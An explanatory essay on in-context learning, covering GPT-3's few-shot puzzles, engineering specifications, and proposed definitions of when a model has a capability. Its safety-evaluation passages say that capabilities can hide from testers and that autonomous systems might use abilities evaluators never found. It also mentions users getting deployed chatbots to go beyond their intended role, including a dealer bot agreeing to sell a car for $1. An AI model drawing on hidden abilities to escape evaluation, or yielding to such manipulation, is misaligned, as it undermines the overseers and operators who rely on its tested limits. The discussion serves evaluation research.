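# In-context learning and the problem of specifying what a general AI model can do

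## Language models, prompts and what it means to specify a system

In-context learning is a change in how a language model performs a task, caused by the text in its input. The model itself does not change, so the same model can do different jobs when given different text. For example, someone who wants complaints sorted by department can give a good model a dozen sorted complaints, or a page of rules, and it will usually sort the rest.

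In-context learning makes it hard to specify in advance what a general AI model can do. Some people argue that new prompts keep bringing out new abilities, so no list made in advance can be complete. Others reply that a prompt can only draw on what the model learned in training, and that testing can find the limits of that. The disagreement matters in practice because engineers normally decide whether to rely on a component by comparing it with a written description of what it does.

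### The parts of a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, called a token. A token is often a whole word and sometimes a fragment of one; *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about four English characters per token. Repeatedly picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the program again produces sentences. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training that ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. GPT-3, the OpenAI model presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), has 175 billion parameters.

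Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token throughout a very large corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. GPT-3 was trained this way on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The procedure does not specify any task, such as translation or arithmetic. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model, usually on a narrower set of examples. In 2020, it typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

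The prompt is everything a model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and documents. The context window limits how much input and output the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists 100,000 tokens for Claude 2 in July 2023 and 2 million for Grok 4.20 in February 2026. The usable space is smaller than advertised because standing instructions and the earlier conversation take up part of it. Even so, a prompt that could once hold a few dozen examples can now hold several textbooks, so users can give a model far more information without changing its weights.

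A model's own output also becomes part of its context, so later steps of the computation can draw on it. In chain of thought, a model uses this by writing intermediate text before its answer. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes two ways to prompt a model to do so. The prompt can include examples that show the reasoning between question and answer, or just the added words "Let's think step by step".

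Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the word "system" for one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. Scaffolding can change test results considerably. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the rate of safe responses differed across scaffold configurations (p < 10⁻⁵⁵), though the size of the effect varied widely between benchmarks.

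### The GPT-3 experiments

Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether a large enough model could infer a task from the prompt alone, without being fine-tuned for it. They tested GPT-3 in three settings. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example. A few-shot prompt contains as many examples as fit in the context window, usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The pretrained weights do not change in any of the three settings.

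A few-shot prompt can be very short. This one, which Lampinen, Chan and colleagues use in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), is complete:

```
hello->bonjour
thank you->merci
goodbye->
```

A prompt might consist of two lines that each pair an English word with its French equivalent, and a third line with only "goodbye". The prompt contains no instruction, and neither "French" nor "translate" appears in it. The first two lines make "au revoir" the likely way to finish the third, so a model that predicts text well will produce it. If the pairs are instead countries and their capitals, and the last line is a country, the same model will supply a capital, with no change to its weights.

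Translation was certainly in GPT-3's training data in some form, so success at it is weak evidence that a model can learn something new. To test that ability, Brown and colleagues designed five word puzzles. In one, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, so that "succession" became `s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n`, and the model had to return the original. Each puzzle used 10,000 common English words of 5 to 14 letters. The few-shot prompts had to fit 100 examples into 2,048 tokens, or about 20 tokens each.

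| Puzzle | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Anagram, first and last two letters in place | 8.91% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Restore a word whose letters have been cycled | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Anagram, only first and last letters in place | 2.28% | 8.62% | 15.1% |
| Restore a reversed word | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

GPT-3 solved the symbol puzzle for about one word in twelve without any examples and two in three with a hundred. (The paper's table gives 67.2% for the latter, but its text gives 66.9%.) The puzzle is harder for a language model than it looks, because GPT-3 receives tokens that average about 0.7 of a word and has to recover the spelling inside them. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model appears to learn these tasks at test time, because it could rarely do them from the instruction alone and such artificial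 puzzles were unlikely to occur in the pretraining text. They could not confirm that the puzzles were absent from that text.

The zero-shot column calls for some caution because all five puzzles came with the same instruction, "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word". In the symbol puzzle the letters are already in the right order and only the symbols need removing, so the instruction describes the task poorly. Part of the jump from 8% to 45% may come from the single example making the task clear. In the last row of the table, a hundred examples of reversed words did not help GPT-3, so examples did not help with every rule that a person could state in one line.

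In a smaller and less formal test, the researchers defined a nonexistent word and had GPT-3 use it in a sentence. Given that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model produced "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is slightly awkward but has a plausible past tense. There were only five such completions, with none retried or left out, so the test is more an illustration than a measurement.

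Comparisons with fine-tuned models were mixed. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, few-shot GPT-3 scored 71.2%, while the best fine-tuned model that also answered without looking anything up scored 60.5%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9% and the best such model scored 36.6%. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones did. Brown and colleagues left open whether examples teach a task or help the model identify one it already knows, which were later called task learning and task recognition. They thought the answer might differ from task to task.

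### Other ways a context can change a model's behaviour

Most research on in-context learning has used the GPT-3 format of labelled examples followed by a new case. Lampinen and colleagues argue that this is a narrow part of in-context learning. They define a sequence task as requiring in-context learning if the best possible predictor that uses the earlier material outperforms the best possible predictor that uses only the current item and its position in the sequence. They propose that training on such tasks produces some kind of in-context learning.

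In-context learning takes many forms, including learning from instructions and roles. In work that Lampinen and colleagues cite, introducing a sentence as the work of a "masterful French translator" gave better translations than a simple few-shot prompt. Explanations placed after the answers in a prompt can improve performance. So can a list of unsolved problems without answers, perhaps because it cues skills the model already has. A model can also take a new definition from a document and use it to answer later questions. With in-context reinforcement learning, a record of trials and rewards in the context leads the model to make better choices.

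The definition of in-context learning is so wide that working out what "it" refers to in an ordinary sentence counts as a minimal case. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem to make the term meaningless. They answer that a model which receives a truly novel definition and uses it correctly is learning in a meaningful sense, and that the simpler cases lie on the same continuum. They also warn that, despite the breadth of the category, a particular model may adapt well to one kind of context and fail at another. The wide definition is still the relevant one for describing a model in advance, because an instruction or a manual in the prompt can change what the model does, just as a list of examples can.

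### Specification in ordinary engineering

Engineers have a settled way of describing components. NASA defines a specification as a document that prescribes "completely, precisely, and verifiably" the requirements, design, behaviour or characteristics of a system or component. Its project guidance requires a description of the inputs, the outputs, the relationships between them, the constraints, and how well the component must perform each function.

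The guidance uses the example of a thrust vector controller, which swivels a rocket engine to steer the vehicle. The engineers first state that the controller shall provide control about the pitch and yaw axes. That is too vague to test, so they specify that it shall swivel the engine by a maximum of 9 ± 0.1 degrees, at a maximum rate of 5 ± 0.3 degrees per second, and supply 40,000 ± 500 pounds of force. A technician can then test whether the part complies, which NASA calls verification. Validation separately checks whether the part serves its intended purpose.

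The designer of the steering can rely on the engine moving 9 degrees, and the designer of the surrounding structure can rely on it moving no farther. People who build neighbouring parts depend on a specification of this kind for both the promised performance and its upper limit.

AI researchers have borrowed the scheme. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates specification and validation, which it describes as defining the system's purpose, from verification, which means assessing whether the system works as specified. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, divide the idea differently. A statement specification describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification describes how to check the result. For "solve x³ − x = 0", the equation serves as both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it. For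 most requests to a language model, neither specification is precise. In one of their examples, a user wants the driving time from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, and gets the flight time from Venice, Italy, to Paris, France.

Stoica and colleagues attribute the difficulty of specifying language model systems to the ambiguity of natural language and the generality of the models. Generality is a different sort of problem from ambiguity, which is easier to resolve because the user can add detail or the model can ask a question. They also grant that conventional software components fall short of a complete specification, because it is hard to describe and test every possible behaviour.

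### A translation model and a general model that translates

If a model is trained only on pairs of French and English sentences, its developers can specify it in roughly the way NASA specifies a controller. The input is a French sentence up to a certain length, the output is an English sentence, and the performance is a score on sentences held back from training. The limits come largely from the training. If the input is a French algebra problem, the expected output is the same problem in English. The model's mistakes, some of them odd, will mostly be bad translations.

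A general model with "Translate into English" at the top of its prompt can be tested on the same sentences. It may well score higher, since general models now rival or beat task-specific ones on many tasks, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The specification still describes the task, but it no longer describes the component. The same weights can translate an algebra problem or solve it, depending on the text in the prompt. Stoica and colleagues mention a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot whose operators intended it for customer service. That intention did not limit what the model would produce, and it agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1.

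Developers may not know every task their model can do. OpenAI filtered the training text of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to keep only English, but about 10 megabytes of French got through. According to Brown and colleagues, the model could still translate between French and English to a non-trivial degree. A description of GPT-2 based on its developers' intentions would have left out translation.

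"Specification" has acquired a second meaning. Brown and colleagues describe the prompt as a form of task specification, and in that sense users write a specification whenever they prompt a model. But a prompt gives the model instructions for one occasion, so even a good one can't replace an engineering specification, which describes to a buyer what a component will do on every occasion the document covers.

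*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes building advanced AI out of services that each perform a bounded task. Anyone planning to do this would want an engineering specification for each service, so that they could test it separately, replace it without rebuilding the rest, and work out what the whole system can do from what its parts can do. Working out what the whole system can do requires an upper limit on what each service can do, which a score on a translation test does not provide.

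## The argument that no fixed list can cover what a general model can do

One way to get an upper limit on a service built from a general model would be to write down everything the model can do. The list might run to thousands of entries, but an engineer could look things up in it. Several groups of researchers have given reasons to think that nobody can write such a list before the model is in use. Their reasons are scattered over different papers. Assembled into one argument, they look like this:

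1. What a model does depends on its prompt.
2. There are too many prompts for anyone to try them all.
3. Some prompts give the model tasks that nobody trained it to do.
4. Nobody can name all of those tasks in advance.

The conclusion is that any list fixed before use is incomplete.

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) come closest to stating the whole argument. Developers train foundation models, such as GPT-3, on broad data and then adapt them to many uses. Bommasani and colleagues write that people can apply such a model in countless unexpected ways, so a list of its current and planned applications does not capture the full range of uses. They add that the space of prompts is "intractable to enumerate", which makes it hard to say definitively that any task is out of reach.

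### How well each premise holds up

It is easy to show that a model's performance depends on the prompt. Bommasani and colleagues note that GPT-3 adds numbers far better when the numbers contain commas, and that small rewordings of a prompt can have large effects. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives an example with images. Some time after the release of a model that handled both images and text, users found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (a graphics engine for video games) to a request markedly improved the image.

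With 100,000 token types, there are 100,000^1000 = (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 different prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is about two pages of text. A computer that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27 of them. Nearly all of the 10^5000 are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^1000 prompts would remain.

The number of possible prompts matters to this argument only if different prompts call for different tasks, including some that nobody planned for. A translation model that accepts 50-token sentences has 10^250 possible inputs, but its developers can still specify what it does because every input calls for the same task.

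The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, and "nobody trained it to do" can mean two things. It can mean that no developer chose the task as a goal of training, which is true of nearly everything GPT-3 does, including translation. Bommasani and colleagues say that in-context learning itself was neither specifically trained for nor anticipated. The phrase can also mean that nothing like the task appeared in the training text. The evidence for that is weaker, and it is inconclusive even for GPT-3's word puzzles.

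The difference matters because, if every task a model can do were somewhere in its training text, a patient enough person could compile the list from the text. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) considers a related hypothesis, that such models get their abilities from predicting human writing. If so, they should not develop abilities unknown to humankind. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies that people had not known. If the hypothesis holds, it limits what these models can do, but only loosely, since nobody has a catalogue of everything that humans can do. It also covers only models trained to predict human text. Bommasani and colleagues had already raised the possibility of training general models through self-play, which would make them more like AlphaZero.

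The usual evidence for premise 4 is a history of surprises. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* contrasts recent models with early ones trained to read handwritten digits, whose limits were trivial to know. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that users have repeatedly found abilities in released models beyond what the developers expected, a gap sometimes called a "capabilities overhang". In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) make the strongest claim, that whole areas of a model's competence may stay unknown until someone happens to provide an input that draws on them, and that its creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities.

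Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic give two examples. In the first, the makers of a fantasy game called AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. In the second, the researchers tested whether language models could predict if a defendant would reoffend. They chose this task because they think language models should not be used for it and people were not using them for it. They prompted models of various sizes with short descriptions of defendants from a dataset of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time. COMPAS, a purpose-built risk-scoring algorithm that uses 137 features of each defendant, was right 66% of the time. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants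 as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

Neither accuracy figure is impressive, but the experiment does show that a general model came close to a dedicated tool at a job nobody had in mind when training it. However, "predicting reoffending", "addition" and "drawing a picture" were all recognized tasks with names before anyone tried them on a language model, so the examples support premise 4 less directly than they seem to. They are better evidence that nobody knew which named tasks a model would be good at.

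Making models larger produces a different kind of surprise. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. A developer can deal with this kind of surprise by testing the finished model, but surprises that come from prompts remain after training has ended.

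### Four meanings of "open-ended"

People who make this argument often call the capabilities of general models "open-ended". The word can express at least four claims, some much stronger than others. A useful test of each claim is whether it is also true of a pocket calculator, which is easy to specify.

| "Open-ended" means that | Pocket calculator | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| the system can do infinitely many tasks | True, or near enough | True, or near enough |
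| no list of names covers all the tasks | False | Depends how broad the names may be |
| no rule predicts success before someone tries the task | False | Disputed |
| nobody can certify that a task is out of reach | False | Disputed |

A system that can do infinitely many tasks can still be easy to specify. A calculator with no limit on digits could do infinitely many sums, and the rule of addition describes them all. A real eight-digit calculator can add about 10^16 different pairs of numbers, and checking them at a thousand sums a second would take over 300,000 years. Nobody needs to, because the designers built the circuit to follow the rule and can check the circuit. Nobody built a language model's weights to follow a rule for each task in this way, so the size of its task space is harder to dismiss, although size alone is not the problem.

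Whether a list can name everything a general model can do depends on how broad the names are. "Responds to text with text" is a complete list with one entry, but it is useless. If the names are as narrow as "adds 4,017 and 366", the list never ends, as it would for a calculator. An incomplete list is a problem only if the missing entries would add information about performance that the existing ones do not provide.

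This leaves prediction and certification, and the argument needs at least one of them. A predictive rule would let us reliably tell, from the description of a task the model has never attempted, whether the model will succeed. Certification means establishing, for one task, that no prompt will get the model to do it. Either is possible without the other. We can be confident that no prompt will make a model pick next week's lottery numbers better than chance, without having a general rule about its other abilities. A rule that is right nine times in ten about ordinary prompts would be very useful to a buyer but would certify nothing, since the prompt that matters may be an odd one that somebody spent a month looking for. In an engineering specification, prediction corresponds to the promised performance and certification to the upper limit.

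### When a model could pick up the missing skill

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the argument to safety certification. They focus on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Safety cases often assume that if a model does not show a dangerous capability in testing, it probably can't cause harm with it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a success in testing sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but they deny that a failure sets an upper bound, partly because of in-context learning.

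Suppose a dangerous task requires several skills and evaluators test a model on each. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if the model is partly competent, it is hard to predict whether it could acquire the missing skills from its context. If it narrowly fails on every skill, it looks safe but could plausibly reach the required level through in-context learning. They conclude that in both cases, failing to bring out a capability is not on its own strong evidence that the model lacks it.

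Narrow failure on everything is less reassuring than it sounds, because a moderate gain on each step of a task can turn a model that almost never completes it into one that usually does. Suppose a task has five steps, all of which must go right, and the model succeeds at each step half the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about 3% of the time (0.5^5). If a good manual in the prompt raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time (0.9^5).

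The argument depends on whether the manual can raise the model's success rate on each step from 50% to 90%, and Barnett and Thiergart offer no measurements of that. Their figures for hidden ability come from improving the software around a model, which raises the same worry in a different way. The passage therefore establishes a possibility, and how seriously to take it depends on how much a context can improve a weak skill. The possibility is much more worrying for a model that nearly passes than for one that scores close to zero on every component.

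Who writes the prompts also matters. To assess misuse by people, evaluators only need to consider what people could elicit, so in principle they could settle the question by reliably searching better than any attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short of this. They are more pessimistic about systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that its evaluators never found. If it can also learn new capabilities autonomously, they say, one should no longer think of it as having a "fixed capability profile".

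### Lists that people have written

Some researchers have nonetheless written lists of what language models can do. One of the most detailed, *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026), divides abilities into 14 domains and 91 subskills, arranged in three layers.

| Layer | Domains | Subskills |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Perception, attention, memory | 12 |
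| Constructed | Semantic language competence, pragmatic language competence, reasoning, emotion, theory of mind | 28 |
| Integrative | Metacognition, social reasoning and interaction, planning and decision-making, creativity and innovation, cultural competence, moral reasoning | 51 |

The list comes from research on people. Fang and colleagues started with textbooks on cognitive psychology and neuroscience and had ten research assistants search fifty years of literature. They then merged some of the candidates and dropped others, such as fine motor control. They use the list to organise research and do not claim that it describes how a model works inside. When they mapped 15,934 papers onto it, six of the 14 domains were studied directly in fewer than 2% of papers, so an ability can be on the list without having been measured much.

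An ability with no human counterpart would be missing from a list made this way. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. But the names on the list are broad enough that most unexpected abilities would fit under one of them. For instance, predicting reoffending would go under "probabilistic/Bayesian reasoning".

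But the heading would not have shown how well the model does the task. Two of the GPT-3 puzzles, removing inserted symbols from a word and restoring a reversed word, could both count as "inductive reasoning", yet examples helped GPT-3 a great deal with the first and hardly at all with the second. Fang and colleagues describe a similar problem, "ability inversion", in which models do well on tasks that people consider advanced but do badly at counting. People therefore can't assume, as they normally would, that a model that succeeds at something hard will also succeed at something easier.

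*ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed list with a growing pool of individual questions from many existing test sets. Users interested in a particular capability draw the relevant questions from the pool to make a custom test. Since no model will have answered every question, Ghosh and colleagues developed a method for combining incomplete results. They report that model rankings barely change with about 95% of the measurements missing, which cuts the cost of testing by up to 20 times.

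This partly agrees with the argument's conclusion, since a growing pool is not a list fixed before use. But a question enters the pool only after somebody has thought to write it, so the pool lags behind discoveries. A specification also has to cover more than stable rankings do, because rankings show a buyer which of two models is better but not what either might do with a prompt unlike anything in the pool.

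### Predicting new tasks from broad skills

The best reply to the argument is that a list can cover tasks without naming each one. If performance on new tasks follows from a modest number of underlying skills, measuring those skills is enough, just as the rule of addition makes it unnecessary to list every sum.

Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, try this within mathematics. They had a language model write a list of 78 capabilities in ten areas, with 8,529 tasks to test them. They agree that testing every capability is infeasible in general. Their method represents each capability's description as a point in a space where similar descriptions lie close together, and assumes that the tested model's score varies smoothly across that space. After testing a few capabilities, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts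 a score for every untested point and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In one version, they next test the capability with the most uncertain prediction, refit, and repeat.

The method depends entirely on the smoothness assumption. Afkanpour and colleagues defend it by citing evidence that models tend to do similarly well on related capabilities, which is reasonable for the branches of mathematics. It may not hold elsewhere, since GPT-3's scores on the two word puzzles are very different even though the puzzles sound alike. The method also only fills in scores between capabilities already on a list, so it does not find any that the list's author, in this case another language model, left out.

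Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose the more ambitious version in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for how much a problem demands of different abilities and kinds of knowledge, and had a language model rate 16,108 problems from 63 tasks on every scale. Testing a model on those problems gives its level on each scale. In their illustration with four abilities, a model with levels (1, 2, 4, 2) is given a problem with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is at 2 and the problem requires 4, and this gap also explains the failure. Across 15 models, predictions based on the demand ratings beat the alternatives they compared, most clearly on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not seen.

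This is direct but partial evidence against the claim that no rule predicts success. The unseen tasks still came from existing benchmarks, and although the rule beat other predictors, it may still be wrong too often to rely on. It also predicts only how a model does on problems as posed, so a cleverer prompt might get a better result.

The scales do include one that applies to in-context learning. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses most of the scales, lists it as "Conceptualisation learning abstraction". Putting a textbook in the prompt might make a problem demand less knowledge and more learning, and its rating could change to match. On this view, the ability to learn from a prompt is one more skill with a measurable level. Critics would answer that this moves the whole question into a single entry on the list. A level for learning is useful as a limit only if it predicts how well the model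 will do with material nobody has tried on it yet.

### Evidence for and against the premises

Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 2, so most of the relevant evidence concerns premises 3 and 4. The evidence on premise 3 includes experiments that separate task learning from task recognition, tests on tasks absent from the training data, and studies that withhold some knowledge in training and then supply it in the prompt. These last studies come closest to the situation Barnett and Thiergart describe. Studies of models that improve through trial and feedback address the same question when the model writes part of its own context.

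Premise 4 matters most as a claim about prediction or certification. Proofs about which computations a prompt can make a model carry out help determine whether there is any limit in principle. Fine-tuning, thorough elicitation and the statistics of finite test sets help determine how tight a limit evaluators can establish in practice. All of this work depends on an agreed standard for when a model counts as having a capability.

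## When a model counts as having a capability

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that researchers have no agreed definition of a capability. In practice, researchers collect questions that seem to require the capability and credit the model with it if it scores well. The result depends on which questions they choose, and teams have disagreed about whether language models can reason about what other people believe. Anwar and colleagues want a definition precise enough to support claims that a capability is absent from a model, partly present, or robustly present. Claims of absence are the hardest to support, and they are needed to set an upper limit on what a model can do.

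### Possession, performance and reliability

A model has a capability if it can succeed under suitable conditions. Its performance is what it does on one occasion, and its reliability is how often it succeeds when the conditions stay the same. Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to serve there and then.

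When a language model has a capability but fails to show it, the obstacle is often some feature of the test. A model that has to count the letters in "strawberry" may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares a wrong count to a failure of perception, which shows little about the model's ability to reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can't answer a false-belief test in the required format, but assigns probabilities to the possible answers that suggest it has the relevant competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that such failures always show a missing ability.

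The prompt can also lower performance. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, tended to write worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that this gap grew with the size of the model.

A high test score can also be misleading. In a philosophical account of model capabilities, Harding and Sharadin (2024) discuss BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Much of its score came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote questions on which these shortcuts gave wrong answers, the score fell.

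They also imagine a program that picks every token at random. This program has a tiny chance of writing any given proof that a language model has written, but nobody would say that it can do mathematics. A definition of capability therefore needs a minimum success rate. The right minimum depends on the task, since even one success may be unacceptable if the task is harmful.

### The existential definition and four awkward prompts

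The simplest definition that respects these points asks only whether a good enough prompt exists. A model M has capability X if some prompt p makes M succeed on the task family X at a rate of at least r:

```
M has X at rate r   if and only if   there is a prompt p such that
    Pr[ M succeeds on q, given p ] ≥ r    for a random question q from X
```

On one definition, a model has a capability if some prompt gets it to succeed on a task family, which is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Harding and Sharadin discuss a slightly wider version, in which the tester may vary other conditions as well as the prompt, and suggest that most machine learning practitioners have this version in mind. It is attractive because a failed prompt never counts against the model, since another prompt might work.

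The trouble is that it counts too many prompts in the model's favour. GPT-3's worst puzzle, restoring 10,000 reversed words, shows how.

If testers could write a new prompt for each question, they could put "succession" in the prompt whenever that was the answer, and any model that can copy text would pass. The definition prevents this by requiring a single prompt for the whole family, so a prompt that gives away one answer helps with only one word in 10,000. This requirement doesn't help if the family has a single member, such as proving one particular theorem, because any model that can copy text would count as capable of proving the theorem if the prompt contained the proof.

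A lookup table gets around the single-prompt rule. At about 20 tokens per entry, a table of all 10,000 reversed words and their solutions takes up 200,000 tokens. That is far too long for GPT-3's window but a tenth of a 2-million-token window. Under the existential definition, a model that can find an entry in a long document and copy it has the capability of restoring reversed words, and every other capability whose answers fit in a table of that size.

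When the prompt contains a full procedure, it is less clear whether the model has the capability. To get a word reversed, the prompt might tell the model to write the letters with spaces between them, copy them out starting from the last, and then remove the spaces. A model that does this correctly on words outside the prompt has done some of the work itself. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) points out that most people learn concepts from instruction without repeating the original discoveries, and can still understand and reason with them. But understanding a result that somebody else supplied doesn't show competence in the investigation that produced it. It is sensible to conclude that the model can carry out the procedure, and to leave open whether it can devise one. The existential definition doesn't distinguish these two abilities. Some models can in principle run any computation that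 a prompt describes, so under this definition they are capable of every computable task.

Finally, the successful prompt might be gibberish that nobody could ever find. It would still exist, so the model would still have the capability. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) gives some reason to take odd prompts seriously. It searched for short prompts that would make a chosen token the model's next output after a passage from Wikipedia. Prompts of ten tokens or fewer worked at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that were already most likely, and they also worked for some of the least likely ones. However, the researchers chose each prompt to produce a token they had already picked, which resembles putting the answer in the prompt. The result shows that short prompts can greatly change a model's output, but not that they can make it solve a family of problems.

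### Putting budgets on the prompt

These cases call for limits on how long the prompt may be, how hard anyone may search for it, and how much information about the task it may supply. With a length limit L, a search limit S and an information limit I, the definition becomes:

```
M has X at rate r within (L, S, I)   if and only if
a search of effort at most S finds a prompt p with
    length(p) ≤ L
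    information(p) ≤ I
    Pr[ M succeeds on q, given p ] ≥ r    for a fresh random q from X
```

A capability that meets this standard is prompt-reachable. The length limit rules out large tables, the search limit rules out prompts that nobody could find, and the information limit rules out prompts that contain answers or, if the tester wishes, procedures. Length is easy to measure in tokens, and search effort in prompts tried or hours spent. Information is harder to measure, but a rough method is to count the tokens in the prompt that give examples, facts or steps rather than state the task.

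The test question has to be one that wasn't used in the search for a prompt, because the search can itself supply information about the answer. Suppose a model guesses at random on a test of 20 yes-or-no questions. About one prompt in a million (2^20) will get a perfect score by luck, so somebody who tries several million prompts will very probably find one. On new questions, the model given that prompt would get only about half right.

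GPT-3's scores on a puzzle that required removing punctuation marks and spaces from inside a word show how the answer to whether a model has a capability depends on how many prompts the evaluator may try. One possible limit is the single instruction that Brown and colleagues wrote.

| Information allowed | Success rate | Capability at r = 40%? | Capability at r = 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 8.26% | No | No |
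| One example, about 20 tokens | 45.4% | Yes | No |
| 100 examples, about 2,000 tokens | 67.2% | Yes | Yes |

The same weights have the capability in half of these cells but not in the rest. A lookup table can't explain the last row, because 100 examples cover only 1% of the 10,000 words. The search limit also matters, because the instruction suited this puzzle badly and a few hours of work on the wording might have changed the "No" at the top of the 40% column.

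Which budget to use depends on the purpose of the claim. The buyer of a translation service cares how well the model translates with the prompt the service will use. Someone worried about misuse has to allow for whatever prompt length, effort and background knowledge an attacker could use.

Earlier definitions already set rough budgets for adapting a model to a task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a model is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick relative to teaching the task from scratch. The tuning may be a prompt or a little extra training. The Codex paper similarly allows prompting, fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, and direct changes to the model, so long as the technique "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". That condition is hard to apply without already knowing which capabilities the model had.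 With a budget on information, testers can at least count how much has been used.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages over many prompts instead of searching for one good one. It counts a capability as present if the model's average score, over a range of similar questions and prompts, is well above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly. A model that succeeds with one prompt in a thousand would usually fail this test but pass the existential test. The average is more informative for a buyer whose customers will write their own prompts. It is a poor guide to what an attacker could do, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

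Testers also have to record the other conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends identifying the exact model and version, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. It also recommends recording the type of access, settings such as the randomness of the output, any extra tools, the hardware, and limits on tokens or queries. Without these details, two testers who use the same prompt but get different verdicts may have no way to find out why.

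### What it means for a model to "try"

Harding and Sharadin add a different requirement, based on a standard idea in philosophy called the conditional analysis. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. A language model may not be the sort of thing that can try, so Harding and Sharadin define a minimal substitute. A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at X. On their account, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries in this sense.

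They propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task, which compares its outputs before and after small changes to the input. Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model outputs 57. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the output, and rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Now suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it will still output 57 when 23 is changed to 24. It is trying to repeat a number, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

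An evaluator would generate many questions, put them to the model under several sets of conditions and discard the outputs that fail the test for trying. If the model reliably succeeds in the remaining cases under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

This account deals well with the prompt that contains the answer. It has more trouble with the lookup table, because a model using a complete table passes the test: its answers change when the question changes and stay the same when only the wording does. Only questions missing from the table would reveal that the model was using one. Harding and Sharadin seem willing to accept this, since they say that a man who had memorised every Ming vase could fairly be called able to spot forgeries. The account also doesn't solve the problem of the unfindable prompt, because it requires only that suitable conditions exist. It can be combined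 with a budget, and for most purposes probably should be.

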